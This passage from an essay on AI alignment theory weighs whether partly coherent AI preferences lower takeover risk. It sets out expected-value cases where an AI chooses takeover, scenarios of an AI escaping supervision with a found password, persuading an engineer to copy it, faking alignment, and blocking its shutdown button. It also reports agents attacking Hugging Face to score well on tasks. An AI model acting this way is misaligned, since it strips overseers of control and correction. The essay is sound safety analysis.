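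"Incoherent" here describes the concept, not an AI's preferences. Arepo, who disclaims expertise in the field, is right that people use the term loosely, as Gallow's two claims show. But we can tighten a loose definition, and the poor record of other armchair predictions is only weak evidence about this one. We can also test specific versions of the prediction, such as by checking whether AI agents interfere with attempts to shut them down across many different assigned goals.

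### Whether internal conflict would protect people

Humans give us reason to doubt that partial coherence protects others much. Suppose a town argues for years about whether to use a marsh for housing or wheat. Its preferences may be circular, and it may change its mind after every election. But both uses require draining the marsh, so the frogs lose their home whichever side wins.

In the same way, an AI's conflicting values could all give it reason to seek power. If resources are useful for most goals, they are useful for most of a single agent's goals. Subagents that disagree about what to do with a data centre might all favour acquiring it.

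One commenter on the debate about error-incoherence thinks the basic case for AI risk requires only that minds tend to have opinions about how the world should be. If a far more capable agent lives next to an anthill, the ants' opinions soon stop mattering. Another commenter added that an agent can tolerate being less coherent than its rivals if it is intelligent enough to limit the damage from its incoherence.

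These arguments show that a partly coherent agent could defeat people, but they give less reason to think it would try. *The bullseye framework*, an essay against predictions of AI doom, criticises early writing on AI for assuming an "absolute fanatical maximiser". An AI with modest aims may have little to gain from a takeover.

Suppose an AI wants only to finish a report by five o'clock, and has a 99% chance of doing so by working normally. If it seized more computers, its chance would rise to 99.9%, but there is a 5% chance that its operators would catch it and stop the work. Its overall chance would then be:

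0.95 × 0.999 ≈ 0.949

The AI does better by working normally. Suppose another AI wants as many paperclips as possible. It can make a million by working normally, or attempt a takeover that has a 5% chance of producing a trillion and otherwise produces none. The attempt would produce 50 billion paperclips on average, so the AI chooses it.

Both AIs are strict expected utility maximisers, so the difference between them comes from the size of their aims. A partly coherent agent could have an enormous aim in one context and modest ones everywhere else. A limited aim can also become dangerous if an AI maximises its probability of achieving it, since more power might always raise that probability slightly.

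Internal conflict could still prevent a takeover if one part of the AI can veto a plan. For example, if one part refuses to deceive the AI's operators and no other part can overrule it, the AI can't carry out a plan that depends on deception. But a value that only sometimes influences behaviour may not block a plan that takes months, because the AI can make progress whenever the value is inactive.

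Weaknesses in reasoning may also offer some protection. williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, argues that current AIs are already somewhat misaligned, and that poor conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming. Conceptual reasoning is the kind philosophers do, on problems that no experiment or proof can settle. williawa opposes efforts to improve it because they could bring coherently misaligned agents sooner. If this is right, the incoherence of current AIs is at most temporarily reassuring, since a sharp left turn might remove this weakness.

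Uneven abilities can also make an AI more dangerous. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, describes AIs that are very good at tasks such as hacking but poor at judging whether an action serves a larger plan. Training may give such an AI a tendency to seek power whether or not it has calculated that power would be useful. A rational agent would wait until it had a good chance of winning, but this one could do serious damage while pursuing a plan that had no chance of working. Taylor therefore expects a period of danger before rational power-seeking becomes a threat, and wants developers to put more effort into limiting what AIs are able to do.

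An attack of this kind would resemble the industrial accidents that Sohl-Dickstein expects from incoherent AI, but accidents can be severe. In July 2026, AI agents mainly trying to score well on their assigned tasks attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Cotra considers the incident far more severe than earlier publicly documented cases of misalignment (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026).

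### Safety on the inputs that matter

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce a mix of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards, and they expect those drives to lead to catastrophe in a much more powerful AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this worry seriously in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), but he thinks it supports a weaker conclusion than theirs.

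Carlsmith agrees that alien drives, or even slightly flawed human values, would be a problem in an AI that pursued long-term outcomes extremely hard. But he says developers only need AIs that follow instructions safely, which allows a much larger margin for error.

For this purpose, the most important motivations are those that make an AI reject opportunities to go rogue. They apply to actions rather than to distant results, as a person's refusal to steal does. If they keep an AI from ever gaining vast power, how it would use that power matters much less. Suppose an AI that maintains a company's servers finds an administrator's password that would let it escape supervision. It is safe in that situation if it leaves the password alone, even if its reason would strike people as bizarre.

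The AI also has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, those that give it an option to go rogue, and not on every conceivable input. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for practical use, including on pictures unlike those in their training, even though they make some mistakes no human would make when someone alters a picture to fool them.

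This answer makes strict maximisation of long-term outcomes something to avoid, but it doesn't make every kind of partial coherence helpful. An AI whose refusals depend on irrelevant details could be very dangerous. If it rejects 99.9% of its opportunities to go rogue and meets 1,000 of them, and each decision is independent, the chance that it rejects them all is:

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

It would therefore have a 63% chance of going rogue at least once. Not every attempt would succeed, but Carlsmith's approach requires an AI to be highly consistent about rejecting opportunities to go rogue, even if it is inconsistent about much else.

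Carlsmith acknowledges that his answer leaves several problems open. An AI with some long-term aims might look for the nearest strategy that its scruples don't block. For example, if it refuses to copy itself to another company's computers, it might persuade an engineer to do the copying. It might also pretend to be aligned during training. And strange motivations are harder to predict in new situations, where developers may have to get things right on the first attempt that matters.

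Carlsmith's optimism applies especially to AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes can help make their successors safe. He takes some comfort from how well current systems already generalise, though someone who expects a sharp left turn will find this less comforting. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power, and he shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm that anyone might need to try.

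### Incomplete preferences as a design aim

Developers could also aim for a particular kind of partial coherence. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

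It is hard to keep an AI with complete preferences from interfering with its shutdown button. If it prefers to keep running, it has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed, and if it prefers to stop, it has a reason to get the button pressed. It has neither reason only if it is exactly indifferent between running and stopping, and a slightly more rewarding project would end that indifference.

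*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the assumptions behind one of the theorems. They include transitivity and a weakened form of independence, but not all four axioms of expected utility theory, so some partly coherent agents could interfere with the button too. The theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about the results of tampering, not about the tampering itself. This would be false of an AI with a strong enough aversion to interfering with its operators.

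Thornley's solution is to give up completeness in one place. He wants an AI to have no preference between any two courses of events in which shutdown comes at different times, but to still have preferences between many in which it comes at the same time. For example, the AI would prefer earning £2 million to earning £1 million before a Tuesday shutdown, but it would have no preference between either of these and earning £1 million before a Monday shutdown.

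Another principle, which Thornley calls Timestep Dominance, covers actions that change when shutdown is likely. The AI compares two options for each possible shutdown time and rejects one if the other is at least as good at every time and better at one or more. For example, it would not block the shutdown button to make a Monday shutdown less likely if blocking left it with 1 unit less value at every possible shutdown time.

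| | Value if shutdown comes on Monday | Value if shutdown comes on Tuesday | Chance of a Monday shutdown | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 |
| Block the button | 9 | 19 | 10% | 18 |

An AI that maximises expected value blocks the button, because blocking has an expected value of 18 and leaving it alone has 15. Thornley's AI leaves the button alone, because blocking it is worse on both days. It ignores how blocking changes the chance of a Monday shutdown, since it has no preference about which day shutdown comes. However, if blocking were just as good as not blocking on each day, the principle wouldn't rule it out.

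Developers could train this gap into an AI's preferences by reducing the reward for a given length each time the AI chooses it. Suppose the AI chooses between a short task and a long one ten times, without remembering its earlier choices. Each task is worth 1 point at first, and its reward falls by 10% each time the AI chooses it. Always choosing the long task earns about 6.5 points, while choosing at random earns about 8.0 on average. The AI therefore learns to choose randomly, which Thornley treats as a sign that it lacks a preference between the two.

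*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* questions whether random choice is the right sign of a gap in an agent's preferences. It considers a gap relevant when the agent won't give up either option to gain the other, and argues that a single-number reward presumably can't train this. If so, an AI might choose randomly in training because that earns the most reward, but still have a definite preference about shutdown outside training.

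The gap might also close later, as *Why Not Subagents?* predicts. Petersen's proof in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* removes one reason for an AI to close it on its own, but further training could still close it. If developers reward an AI for keeping a project going for months, they may teach it to prefer longer runs.

A sharp left turn would be a harder test. An AI with Thornley's preferences doesn't prefer achieving more before a later shutdown to achieving less before an earlier one, so it wouldn't have the same reason to resist shutdown as the AI in Soares's OpenMind story. That is an advantage over just training an AI to obey the shutdown button. But the AI still has to apply the gap correctly in situations it never met in training. For example, it might be neutral about when its original program stops but care a great deal about whether a copy on another computer keeps running.

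Thornley's proposal also doesn't give an AI good goals. An AI that never resists shutdown can still do a great deal of harm before anyone shuts it down, and one analysis that divides the sharp left turn into three claims includes the possibility that people won't notice in time.
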